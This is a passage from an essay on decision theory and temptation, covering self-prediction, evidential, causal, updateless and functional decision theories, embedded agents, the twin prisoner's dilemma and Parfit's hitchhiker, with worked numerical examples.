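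Hieronymi's discussion suggests that this approach overlooks the fact that the later decision is Procrastinate's own. When he enters p into his calculation, he treats that decision as though it were somebody else's. She regards this split between planner and later decider as an ordinary kind of weakness of will, but she doesn't think he should ignore it. If he can't find a way to make himself write the review, declining is more responsible than accepting and simply resolving to do better.

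### Using a forecast as an excuse

Predicting one's own weakness can also make it easier to give in to it. In *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020), Stephen White accepts that responsible people have to manage their own failings and often need to predict them to do so. In one of his examples, a woman expects to say something cruel if she phones her mother on Mother's Day, so it seems reasonable for her to write instead. But White also describes Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets. When a friend tells him one, Pierre immediately reveals it to amuse other people, on the grounds that he would have let it slip eventually.

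White's explanation is that people should not use their own expected failings to obtain benefits they would have to give up if they were more virtuous or strong-willed. The daughter gains no such benefit by writing, but Pierre gets a laugh that he would have to give up if he were loyal. White thinks Pierre might be justified if he revealed the secret now because he would otherwise reveal it later and do his friend more harm.

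*Rules, Rights, and Hedges*, by Schwenkler and Bierson, explains Pierre's mistake differently. An ordinary reason concerns something good or bad that an act would bring about, and a person can weigh it against other reasons. A rule or a right limits which acts she may consider at all. Schwenkler and Bierson think Pierre goes wrong because he treats betraying his friend as another bad outcome to weigh against the benefits of choosing a good moment for it.

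Another of White's examples is closer to temptation. A doctor has told a patient to keep to a strict diet, but the patient has never kept to one for long, so he sees little point in refusing a pizza at lunch. White's rule forbids this excuse, but EDT allows it. If he is very likely to abandon the diet whatever he does today, refusing the pizza is poor evidence that he will reach his goal, and the pleasure of eating it may be worth more. CDT gives the same answer if refusing would have little effect on his later meals. Someone who thinks he should refuse anyway needs a reason that neither calculation includes.

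### What an agent learns from its own act

The forecast must also leave the agent something to learn from its act, because an act is no evidence of what the agent already knows. Evidentialists based the tickle defence on this point to answer cases like the following. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Smoking is then a sign of the gene, so EDT seems to advise against it, although abstaining would not prevent cancer. Evidentialists reply that the gene affects the choice only through the desire. An agent that feels this desire, or "tickle", already has evidence of the gene, and smoking would add none.

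This reply makes EDT agree with CDT in the smoking case, but it also weakens the evidential argument for self-control. If today's choice is evidence about later ones only because the agent's impulsiveness causes both, an agent that already knows how impulsive it is learns nothing more about its later choices by resisting today.

An evidentialist can defend the argument by denying that agents know themselves so well. People often misjudge how strongly they will feel a temptation and may have to learn about their own motives from what they do. The evidentialist can also argue that a choice can reveal the result of the agent's decision procedure even when it reveals nothing new about the agent's desires.

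A long record of past choices weakens both defences, because it shows how desires and reasoning have worked together. Suppose an agent believes that it resists with the same unknown probability on every occasion. It has resisted a times and yielded b times, at least once each. It represents what it knows by a Beta distribution with parameters a and b, a standard way of spreading belief over an unknown rate. Its probability of resisting is then a / (a + b). Resisting now would add 1 to a, and yielding would add 1 to b, so

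p = (a + 1) / (a + b + 1)

q = a / (a + b + 1)

d = 1 / (a + b + 1)

An agent that has resisted three times and yielded twice has a signal strength of 1/6. After a hundred choices, the signal strength is below 0.01. It does not depend on the balance between resisting and yielding, so an agent that has usually resisted has no more evidential reason to resist than one that has usually yielded over the same number of choices.

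In the example with 60 and 100, these signals soon become too weak. No record of this kind could meet the threshold of 0.585 for ten later choices. An agent that looks a year ahead needs d to exceed 0.31, which is possible with two past choices but not three. Even an agent that looks fifty years ahead should yield once it has made six choices. Since it chooses every five days, its evidential reason to resist lasts less than a month.

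The result is different if the agent is unsure which of two fixed types it is, one that always resists or one that always yields. At the first choice, p is 1 and q is 0, so d is 1, and resisting would be conclusive evidence that the agent will always resist. After that choice, the agent knows its type, so later choices provide no further evidence about it.

The steady agent resists 90 per cent of the time and the impulsive agent 10 per cent, so both are less extreme. The table compares the signal strength for two agents. One is equally likely at the start to be steady or impulsive, and the other pools its record in a Beta distribution.

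| Times resisted | Times yielded | d, pooled record | d, steady or impulsive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.64 |

For the agent in the last column, a choice is strong evidence when the agent's record is evenly mixed. This fits Ainslie's remark that the present choice matters most to people who have had some failures but still have hope. But after resisting ten times and yielding ten times, a sensible agent would begin to doubt that it belongs to either type. It would more naturally conclude that it resists about half the time, which is the pooled-record case again, with a signal strength near 0.05.

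An agent may also have reason to give older choices less weight, for instance if it thinks its character changes. If it multiplies the weight of all earlier choices by w each time it makes a new one, the signal strength settles at 1 − w instead of falling towards zero. For example, it settles at 0.5 if each choice counts half as much as the next. But if the agent's character changes this quickly, today's choice is also a poor guide to what it will do in a year, so it can't apply the same signal strength to every later choice.

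The calculations therefore support the evidential argument mainly near the start of a series of choices, or after a change that makes past choices a poor guide. Someone who has faced the same temptation hundreds of times, and has no reason to think today is different, learns almost nothing about herself by resisting once more. Any reason she still has to resist must come from something else, such as the effect a lapse would have on her confidence.

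### Forecasts that change the choice

The Beta calculation treats an agent's forecast as a report on its conduct that does not influence it. But the forecast can affect the choice, as it does in Ainslie's theory. Let x now be the forecast probability that an agent will resist, and let f(x) be the probability that it really does resist once it believes the forecast. The forecast is accurate only if

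f(x) = x

Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. An agent may have several fixed points, one, or none:

| How the agent responds to the forecast | f(x) | Accurate forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Resists only when confident | 1 if x is above 0.67, otherwise 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Grows complacent as its confidence rises | 1 − x | 0.5 |
| Does whatever the forecast makes less likely | 1 if x is below 0.5, otherwise 0 | None |

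In the top row, either extreme forecast is self-fulfilling. The agent yields if it expects to yield and resists if it expects to resist. In the earlier example, a lapse could similarly tip the agent from steady resistance into steady yielding. The agent's incentives are the same under both forecasts, so it can't use them to tell which forecast to believe. Nor can it adopt the better forecast just because it wants that one to be true. In Hieronymi's terms, a benefit of resisting bears on whether to resist but is not evidence that the agent will.

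In the bottom row, any forecast the agent believes about itself is inaccurate. If it expects to resist, it relaxes and yields, and if it expects to yield, it makes an effort and resists. This is possible only because its behaviour changes abruptly at 0.5. If f is continuous, there is always at least one fixed point, which is a forecast that remains accurate when the agent believes it, although it may be as uninformative as 0.5.

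Amanda Askell proposes in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) that nobody can always predict a free agent's choices, even with full information about the agent and its situation, and even if those choices aren't random. One example would be an agent that hears each forecast and does the opposite. An observer could still predict this agent correctly by keeping the forecast secret, but the agent can't hide its own forecasts from itself.

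Self-defeating forecasts can also make a decision unstable while the agent is still thinking. In Death in Damascus, a man knows that Death is waiting for him in either Aleppo or Damascus and is very good at predicting where he will go. Leaning towards either city gives him evidence that Death is there, so the other looks safer. Rabinowicz uses this case against the strong thesis. The man keeps changing his mind because he keeps updating the probability of his own choice, which would be hard to explain with a theory that gave him no such probability.

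*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, considers a predictor that tells an agent its forecast of the agent's choice. If the agent always does the opposite, the predictor can't announce a correct forecast. If more than one forecast would come true once announced, the predictor can control the agent by choosing which one to announce. The agent may be able to prevent this by deciding beforehand how it will respond to each announcement.

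### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can also go wrong because it is certain of its present choice. In the five-and-ten problem, which Demski and Garrabrant use to illustrate this, an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It should obviously take the $10. But suppose it knows its own program so well that it is certain it will take the $5. To compare the two acts by conditional probabilities, it has to work out the probability of some outcome B given that it takes the $10:

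P(B | takes $10) = P(B and takes $10) / P(takes $10) = 0 / 0

The result is undefined, as it is for an agent that always resists or always yields. For example, once an agent knows that it always yields, it has no value for p, the probability of resisting later if it resists now, so it can't use the evidential argument to determine whether resisting would be better.

An agent that reasons by logical proof may reach a definite answer, and the answer may be wrong. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that searches for proofs about how much it will receive for each act. If it proves that taking the $5 pays more, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Let S be the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing." The agent can then reason as follows:

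1. Suppose that S has a proof. With enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The first half of S is then true, because the agent takes the $5 and gets $5.
3. The second half is also true, because in standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever its "if" clause is false, and the agent does not take the $10.
4. So if S has a proof, S is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove step 4 can also prove S itself.

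The agent therefore finds a proof of S and takes the $5. It has made no logical error, but S is true only because the agent never takes the $10, so S doesn't show what the agent would get by taking the $10. Further thought doesn't help, because the agent's choice keeps S true.

People seldom have this difficulty. Someone who is sure that she will take the $10 may think that she would have to be blind to take the $5, but this does no harm because the $5 still looks worse. The formal agent, however, makes a similarly strange assumption about the $10, the better option. Demski and Garrabrant think that human decision-making must involve something that nobody yet understands well enough to formalize.

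Levi's weak thesis would rule out the problem, since an agent that is certain to take the $5 would have no choice to make. But the thesis does not show how an agent that knows its own program could keep both options open. One suggestion is to leave the agent slightly uncertain about its act. The conditional probability is then defined, but it may still mislead. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects the right path to go badly because it would be malfunctioning if it went that way. An agent that could resist only through a malfunction might similarly expect no lasting benefit from resisting. It would then yield every time and never test that belief.

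Another remedy is to make the agent occasionally try each option, at moments it can't predict, so that it learns what each one leads to. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a random act can have different consequences from the same act done as a matter of course. An employer who can read an applicant's program might overlook a single random theft but would not hire someone who steals by policy. With temptation, the difference affects what a choice indicates about later choices. An agent that resists at random is like the earlier one whose choice depended on a coin. It could learn from these experiments whether resisting builds a habit, but not how strongly a deliberate choice to resist would predict its later choices.

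## Choosing a whole policy instead of a single act

An agent that uses the evidential argument decides what to do now and forecasts its later choices. It could instead compare whole policies, each of which specifies its later choices, and adopt the best one. It would then not need to forecast those choices, but it would still have to carry out the policy when the time came. Decision theories differ on whether a policy, like an act, can be evidence about the agent and its surroundings.

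### Three ways to value a policy

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) extends CDT and EDT from single decisions to a series. In its model, an agent alternates between acting and receiving a percept (an observation that brings it some utility) until a fixed final step. A hidden state may influence both the agent's actions and its percepts. In Newcomb's problem, the hidden state is whether the opaque box contains the million.

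Let h be the history so far, a the next action, e the percept that follows it, and u(e) the utility of that percept. Let π be the rest of the policy, which says what the agent would do after each possible percept. There are two evidential ways to value a policy and one causal way:

- Act-evidential: V(h, a) = Σ P(e | h, a) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]
- Policy-evidential: V(h, a) = Σ P(e | h, a, π) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]
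- Causal: V(h, a) = Σ P(e | h, do(a)) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

The sum runs over the possible percepts, and V(h, a, e) is the value of continuing with the policy after e. The formulas differ only in the probability they give to the next percept. An act-evidential agent first updates its beliefs about the hidden state on its next action. A policy-evidential agent also updates them on everything it would do later. With do(a), the agent imagines its action being set from outside, so the action is no longer evidence about the hidden state. Under all three formulas, the agent still treats its past actions as evidence.

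The two evidential formulas can disagree because a later action may be informative before the agent takes it. If infected people tend to pet cats, an agent that would refuse to pet one has some reason to think itself healthy, even before it meets a cat. A causal formula that intervened on the whole policy would give the same results as the one that intervenes on a single action. The agent learns nothing about the hidden state by imagining that someone has set its actions from outside, however many are set. Later actions can still affect the percepts that follow them, but not the next percept, which comes before them.

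All three kinds of agent adopt a policy only if each action in it will still be the best one when they take it. A policy-evidential agent therefore can't make rain less likely by planning to do something very improbable whenever it rains, because once it was raining, the agent would usually prefer to do something else.

### The kitten and the doctor

Everitt and colleagues compare the three formulas using an imaginary parasite that makes people fond of cats. Half of all agents have it. Infected agents pet a kitten 80 per cent of the time and healthy agents 20 per cent. Petting has a utility of 1 and the illness has a utility of −10, but petting does not cause the illness. In a single choice, an EDT agent values petting at −7 and not petting at −2, because petting is a sign of infection. A CDT agent values petting at −4 and not petting at −5, so it pets the kitten.

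In the sequential version, the agent first decides whether to see a doctor, who charges 4 and removes the parasite. An agent that stays away is certain to meet a kitten if it is healthy, but has only a 20 per cent chance of meeting one if it is infected. An infected agent that meets no kitten falls ill at once.

| Agent | Value of staying away | Value of the doctor | Sees the doctor | Would pet a kitten |
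|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act-evidential | −4.3 | −4 | Yes | No |
| Policy-evidential | −3.5 | −4 | No | No |
| Causal | −4.4 | −4 | Yes | Yes |

The act-evidential agent gives itself a 0.4 chance of falling ill without meeting a kitten and a 0.6 chance of meeting one. If it meets one and doesn't pet it, its probability of being infected falls to 1/21. Staying away from the doctor is worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21), or about −4.3. The policy-evidential agent knows that it would not pet a kitten, and uses this as evidence when deciding whether to see the doctor. Its probability of falling ill without meeting a kitten drops from 0.4 to 10/31, or about 0.32, and staying away is worth about −3.5.

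This last result depends on the model requiring a second action, which has no effect, from agents that fall ill without meeting a kitten. The policy specifies this action too, and the model gives the agent only an even chance of matching it, so conditioning on the policy halves the weight of these cases. Without this action, conditioning on the policy would slightly raise the probability of infection, from 0.5 to about 0.51, because healthy agents always meet a kitten and sometimes pet it, while infected agents rarely get the opportunity. Staying away would then be worth about −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent would see the doctor.

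The agent might instead know that it would refuse if it ever met a kitten. That is true of 80 per cent of healthy agents and 20 per cent of infected ones, so its probability of infection would be 0.2 and staying away would be worth −2. The answer therefore depends on what it means to condition on a choice the agent may never face. Someone who plans to resist a temptation she may never meet would have the same difficulty in judging how much she can learn about herself from the plan.

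### Paying for a contract

In another example, Everitt and colleagues let an agent in Newcomb's problem buy an external precommitment. Before the prediction, the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that makes it owe $2,000 if it takes both boxes. An agent that has signed does better by taking one box, so the predictor expects it to take one. The table gives the value of each policy when the predictor is wrong 1 per cent of the time about an agent that does not sign.

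| Policy | Both evidential versions | Causal version |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, take one box | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| Sign, take both | $699,000 | $699,000 |
| Refuse, take one box | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Refuse, take both | $11,000 | $501,000 |

Only the causal agent signs. Without the contract it would take both boxes, and it gives the opaque box an even chance of being full, so it would pay up to $499,000 to sign. An evidential agent would pay at most $10,000, which is the value of removing the 1 per cent risk of error. If the contract came after the prediction, the causal agent would also refuse it, because signing could no longer affect what is in the box.

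Evidential agents also face a difficulty if they can look into the opaque box before choosing. A policy-evidential agent values "look, then take one box whatever is there" at $990,000, the same as taking one box without looking. But it would abandon the first policy once it saw the million, because it would then value taking both boxes at $1,001,000 and taking one at $1,000,000. Since it can foresee this, it avoids looking. A policy-evidential agent therefore uses its whole policy as evidence but is not a resolute chooser, because it selects only policies that it would later want to follow.

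Everitt and colleagues judge a theory by whether an agent that follows it gets the most utility, which they call winning. By this standard, CDT does badly in the versions of Newcomb's problem. A causal agent either takes both boxes and usually finds one empty, or pays $300,000 for a commitment that an evidential agent does without. EDT does badly in the parasite examples because evidential agents give up a harmless pleasure. Everitt and colleagues conclude that neither theory is the final answer. Causal theorists who defend taking both boxes would reject winning as the standard.

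None of these agents faces a temptation, because their preferences do not reverse. Each adds up utility over a fixed lifetime and values its percepts in the same way throughout. Everitt and colleagues chose a fixed lifetime to prevent reversals. If the agent always looked the same number of steps ahead, its horizon would move forward with each step, and it could abandon its earlier plans.

The formulas also rule out the evidential argument about self-control. An agent evaluating a policy takes its later actions from that policy, so its present act is not evidence about whether it will resist tomorrow, though that act may be evidence about an infection or the contents of a box.

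### Planning without memory

In the absent-minded driver problem, a driver's route home has two exits. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The exits look identical, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

Since he can't tell the exits apart, he needs a single rule for both. If he always leaves, he gets 0, and if he always continues, he gets 1. He does better by choosing at random. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is

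4 × p × (1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest when p is 2/3, and the expected payoff is then 4/3.

Now suppose that he is on the road and reaches an exit. On three average trips under this plan, he reaches the first exit three times and the second exit twice, so he might think there is a 0.6 chance that he is at the first. He could then ask what would happen if he continued with a new probability r from here on:

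0.6 × (4r − 3r²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3r)

Keeping r at 2/3 gives 1.6, but lowering it to 1/3 gives 1.8. He seems to have a reason to change his plan, even though he has learned only what he expected to learn when he set out.

Changing it would be a mistake, because continuing with probability 1/3 at every exit would earn him an average of only 1 per trip instead of 4/3. The calculation goes wrong partly because it counts a trip twice if he reaches both exits. It also assumes a 0.6 chance that he is at the first exit, which is correct only if he continues with probability 2/3.

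He can avoid the error in two ways. The first is to treat his present choice as separate from the one at the other exit, where he continues with probability 2/3. Leaving now is then worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, and continuing is also worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. The second is to treat one choice as applying at both exits but count each trip only once. Every trip reaches the first exit, so this gives the original formula and 2/3 again.

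*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) lists the driver's problem among those related to the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. Philosophers disagree about what probability she should give to heads when she wakes. "Halfers" say 1/2, because she always knew that she would wake. "Thirders" say 1/3, because only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads. The driver's figure of 0.6 comes from counting as thirders do.

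Armstrong observes that a halfer who follows EDT generally makes the same decisions as a thirder who follows CDT. These combinations correspond to the driver's two ways of avoiding the error. Armstrong proposes setting aside the dispute about probability and looking directly for the right decision, which also depends on how much Beauty's waking selves care about one another. Suppose that at each awakening she can buy a ticket for x that pays 1 if the coin landed tails. If she cares about her total winnings, buying every time gains her 1 − 1.5x on average, so she should buy at any price below 2/3. If she cares about her average gain per awakening, its expected value is 0.5 − x, so she should buy only below 1/2.

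The driver can't make an exception for one exit because he can't tell which exit he is at. An agent facing temptation usually knows which occasion it is facing, so it can make an exception. The agent in the earlier example, which had ten more choices after today's, valued resisting every time at 99.0 and yielding every time at 91.9, so it would resist if it had to follow the same rule on all eleven occasions. But if it knows which day it is, it can also choose the policy of yielding today and resisting afterwards, which it prefers because it values that policy at 109.0. Comparing whole policies therefore favours resistance only if something rules out the exception, as a bright line does in Ainslie's theory.

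### Updateless choice

An updateless agent chooses the policy that was best before it observed anything, and follows that policy whatever it observes. Unlike a policy-evidential agent, it does not drop a policy because it would later prefer to do something else. Demski and Garrabrant describe this as doing whatever the agent's earlier self would have committed to do.

A card game illustrates the difference between choosing a whole policy and choosing a single act. Alice receives a High or Low card at random and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is High, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's payoff rewards him for stating his true belief, and he is good at working out how Alice reasons.

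| Alice's policy | Loss with a Low card | Loss with a High card | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a Low card | 0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Never show a card | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |

If Alice shows only Low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is High. She does better on average if she never shows a card, because Bob must then guess. If she looks and sees that her card is Low, she would lose nothing by showing it and 25¢ by hiding it, but an updateless Alice still hides it.

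She uses the card she sees to choose her action, since an updateless policy can assign different actions to different cards, but not to judge which policy is best. The obvious objection is that she is ignoring some of what she knows when she judges policies. Hiding the Low card costs her 25¢ for the sake of the case where she holds a High card, and she knows she is not in that case.

A defender can reply that Bob responds to Alice's policy and not only to her act. If Alice would always show a Low card, she could not have kept a High card secret. Over many games, a player who never shows her card loses half as much as one who shows it when it is Low. A critic can accept this and still think that Alice should show her Low card if she will play only once, just as causal decision theorists can see the advantage of being a one-boxer and still recommend taking both boxes. The defender and the critic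 disagree about whether reason applies to the policy or to the act.

Another limit, which Demski and Garrabrant accept, is that updateless choice makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation. A realistic agent sometimes thinks of possibilities that had not occurred to it before. If it never considered a situation when it chose its policy, it has no earlier decision to follow. It could ask what its earlier self would have decided after considering the situation, but it would need its present understanding to answer.

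Temptation is a different problem because only the worker's preferences have changed on her coffee break, so she has no observation to set aside. If she judges policies by her present preferences, she will still choose the policy of watching a second episode today and stopping after one on other days. To keep her plan, she would have to judge policies by her earlier preferences, which is resolute choice.

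Armstrong's own theory, which he describes as a version of updateless choice for cases like Sleeping Beauty, makes this restriction explicit. He assumes an agent can commit itself to a later decision unless its later self will forget the commitment or have different preferences. On Sunday, Beauty can therefore commit both of her waking selves, but on Monday she can't commit her Tuesday self. Some of the commitment methods he mentions are external, such as leaving money in escrow. He also suggests an agent might simply decide to be consistent and make the effort, but he doesn't explain how this would work for an agent whose preferences have changed.

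### Agents that predict their own actions

The agents Everitt and colleagues describe start with an accurate model of their environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) is about agents that have to learn about their environment and themselves at the same time. A standard model-based agent predicts what will happen if it takes a certain action, while an embedded Bayesian agent also predicts which action it will take.

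Its hypotheses are about "universes". Each universe λ describes both how the environment behaves and how the agent acts in it. The agent gives every universe a weight, w, and averages their predictions to get its overall forecast, ρ. When it takes an action, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule:

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

A universe gains weight if it gave the action a higher probability than the average forecast did. The agent then uses the new weights to predict the next percept and updates them again after receiving it.

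This produces evidential reasoning, because an agent's action may be evidence about its environment as well as about itself. A causal agent would update the weights only on percepts. Meulemans and colleagues chose the act-evidential version partly because it allows new forms of cooperation. They also note that current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily represent causal interventions.

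The difference matters only if the agent thinks its policy and its environment are connected. If it regards them as independent, its actions give it no evidence about the environment, and it behaves like a standard agent. Meulemans and colleagues argue that such connections are common when the environment contains other agents. Several AI systems may be copies of the same model, or separate agents may arrive at similar solutions to the same problem. They also argue that a universe with two identical agents is simpler to describe than one with two different agents, so an agent that favours simple hypotheses should take the possibility seriously.

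### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent knowingly plays a single round against an exact copy of itself. If both cooperate, each receives 2. If both defect, each receives 1. If only one defects, it receives 3 and the other receives nothing. A causal agent defects, since it receives 1 more by doing so whatever its copy does. An embedded agent expects its copy to make the same choice, so it compares 2 with 1 and cooperates.

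The agent does not need to be certain that it faces a copy. Let p be the probability that the other agent cooperates given that this one does, and q the probability that it cooperates given that this one defects. Cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 1 + 2q, so cooperating is better when p − q is above 0.5. The condition for resisting temptation is of the same kind, with the agent's own later choices in place of the other agent's choice.

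Meulemans and colleagues also consider two identical agents that play many rounds, care only about the present one, and do not know at first that they are identical. Each gives probability α to the other being its copy. Otherwise, it thinks, the other follows some policy drawn independently from the same range. Let m be the proportion of policies in that range, by weight, that would have defected in every round so far. After a run of mutual defection, the probability of facing a copy is

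α / (α + (1 − α) × m)

The agents cooperate once this is above 0.5. For example, suppose α is 0.2 and m falls towards 0.1 as the run gets longer.

| Rounds of mutual defection | m | Probability of facing a copy | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.31 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.43 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.54 | Cooperate |

Each round in which both agents act the same way makes it more likely that they are copies, even though both are defecting. From the fourth round on, they always cooperate. If α were 0.05, the probability of facing a copy would never rise above about 0.34 during a run of defection, so they would defect forever. Two pairs of agents with the same rewards can therefore end up with opposite policies because they started with different beliefs.

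Game theorists usually describe stable behaviour as a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing its policy while the others kept theirs. Mutual cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma is never a Nash equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues define two alternatives that allow for connections between agents:

- In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs.
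- In an embedded equilibrium, the agents also share one method for working out how the others' behaviour would differ if they acted differently themselves.

Mutual cooperation between twins can be an equilibrium of both kinds. An agent that doesn't treat its acts as evidence can also reach it if it wrongly believes that its cooperation causes the other agent to cooperate. An agent's behavior alone therefore doesn't show which way it reasons.

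### When predictions converge

Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents in a repeated game eventually come as close as one likes to a subjective embedded equilibrium, with probability as near to 1 as one likes. The theorem has these conditions:

- The game goes on for ever, and each agent sees every past action and knows its own rewards.
- Each agent always takes the action that is best according to its beliefs, looking ahead without limit.
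- Each agent gives some weight to the universe it is really in. This is the grain-of-truth condition.
- Each agent gives some probability to every possible finite history, so that it can evaluate actions it does not expect to take. This is the grain-of-uncertainty condition.

If all the agents also start with the same beliefs, their behaviour approaches an embedded equilibrium.

The grain-of-truth condition is hard to meet because the real universe contains the agent. Suppose two agents each keep a list of policies the other might follow. If the first agent's best policy is missing from the second agent's list, adding it changes the second agent's beliefs. This may change the second agent's own best policy, and the new one may be missing from the first agent's list. Meulemans and colleagues construct idealised agents whose hypotheses avoid this regress, but these agents are mathematical standards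 that no one could run as programs.

The result is also weaker outside repeated games of this kind. If agents see only part of what happens and have to learn their rewards, any set of deterministic policies, however bad, can be a subjective embedded equilibrium under some beliefs. For example, an agent may be convinced that any change of policy would be disastrous, so it never changes its policy and never finds out that it was wrong.

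### A single agent's later choices

The prediction part of the theory also applies to a single agent. If the agent meets the grain-of-truth condition, its forecasts of its own actions almost certainly converge on what it does. The updating formula contradicts Levi's strong thesis because it includes ρ(a | h), a probability for the act the agent is choosing.

Whether such an agent could use the evidential argument for resisting temptation depends on how it plans. An agent that looks ahead without limit works out the best policy for all of its later actions and ignores its forecasts of what it will do. Resisting now therefore gives it no evidence that it will resist later, as in the formulas of Everitt and colleagues.

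Meulemans and colleagues also describe a one-step planner, which chooses only its next action and relies on self-prediction for the rest. It values an action as

Q(h, a) = Σ ρ(e | h, a) × [(1 − γ) × r(e) + γ × V(h, a, e)]

Here r(e) is the reward that comes with the percept, γ is a constant discount factor, and V is the value the agent expects if it goes on behaving as it predicts. The agent updates these predictions on its present action. If it is unsure whether it is steady or impulsive, resisting now makes it expect to resist more often later, which affects the value of resisting. The signal strength d therefore enters the calculation. Because γ is constant, the agent discounts exponentially, so discounting does not make its preferences reverse. Nobody has yet shown how the theory works for an agent that discounts hyperbolically.

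A one-step planner can also learn to plan further ahead. Once it predicts that it will keep choosing this way, looking one step beyond its prediction amounts to looking two steps ahead, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues show that the planner approaches unlimited planning if a further condition holds, but nobody has proved that useful sets of hypotheses meet this condition, and one important set does not. The condition is unnecessary if the agent deliberately looks further ahead as time passes.

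An agent can forecast its own behaviour accurately without knowing what a lapse would lead to. Suppose an agent has resisted a thousand times and gives equal weight to two universes, one in which it would go back to resisting after a lapse and one in which it would yield ever after. In both universes, its chance of lapsing at each choice before its first lapse is one in a million, so its record fits both equally well and leaves their weights unchanged. If it resists now, the agent is almost certain that it will resist later, but if it yields, it gives later resistance a probability of about 0.5.

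The signal strength is therefore about 0.5, although a record of that length would have reduced it almost to zero for the agent that pooled its choices in a Beta distribution. Causal theorists can count this signal too, because in the second universe the lapse itself changes what the agent does later. But the agent can't learn which universe it is in by resisting further. It would have to yield to find out, and in the second universe it would then go on yielding.

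## Functional decision theory and the psychology it requires

An agent that uses the evidential argument asks what its present choice indicates about its later ones. An agent that uses FDT asks what would follow if its decision procedure gave one answer rather than another. If it will use the same procedure for its later choices, it will reach the same answer then as now. This gives it a reason to resist a recurring temptation without external precommitment and without estimating how well one choice predicts the next. But the agent has to keep using the procedure and act on its answers.

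### Choosing the output of a procedure

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, treat a decision procedure as a mathematical function that takes an agent's beliefs, goals and observations and returns an action. Their rule is to choose the action a that maximises

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here V is the utility of the outcome, P is the agent's probabilities, x is what it has observed, and G describes which facts depend on which. FDT(P, G, x) is the output of the agent's own procedure on those inputs. With do(...), the agent imagines that this output is a and that everything depending on it changes to match, while the rest stays as it is. Under CDT, it would imagine changing only its physical act and the effects of that act.

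Two working calculators that add 6288 and 1048 will both show 7336, even if neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence, because both displays depend on the same sum. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours match only by coincidence, so the colours are not subjunctively dependent. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020, *Journal of Philosophy*) relies on the same notion in its presentation of FDT.

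In Newcomb's problem, a predictor that works out how the agent reasons is like the second calculator. When the agent imagines that its procedure returns "one box", it also imagines that the predictor's model of the procedure returned the same answer. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, taking one box yields $990,000 on average and taking both yields $11,000, so the agent takes one box, as it would under EDT.

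EDT and FDT disagree when an act is evidence of something that does not depend on the agent's decision procedure. Suppose a homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A perfect and honest predictor who knows the truth then writes to ask for $1,000. The predictor sends this letter only if either the house is sound and she will pay, or it has termites and she won't. Under EDT, she should pay on receiving the letter, because paying is then certain evidence that the house is sound. The tickle defence doesn't help, since she would have this evidence even if she knew her own desires perfectly. Under FDT, she should refuse. Her procedure affects whether the letter arrives but not whether there are termites, so paying would cost her $1,000 whenever the house was sound and gain her nothing.

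FDT therefore lets an agent count fewer kinds of links between one choice and the next than EDT does. The agent can count the effects of resisting now and a shared decision procedure, but not a shared trait such as impulsiveness.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

In a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit, with amounts supplied by Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take it to the city if it will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She can't enforce the payment, but she can tell with 99 per cent accuracy whether the agent is lying when it promises to pay. Dying is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

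Once the agent reaches the city, paying would cost it $1,000 and gain it nothing, so it should refuse under both CDT and EDT. If it knows in the desert that it will refuse, it can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will almost certainly leave it there.

An FDT agent asks what would happen if its procedure returned "pay" or "refuse" for an agent that had arrived in the city. The driver's judgement also depends on that output.

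| Output in the city | Driver judges correctly (99%) | Driver is mistaken (1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | −$10,990 |
| Refuse | −$1,000,000 | $0 | −$990,000 |

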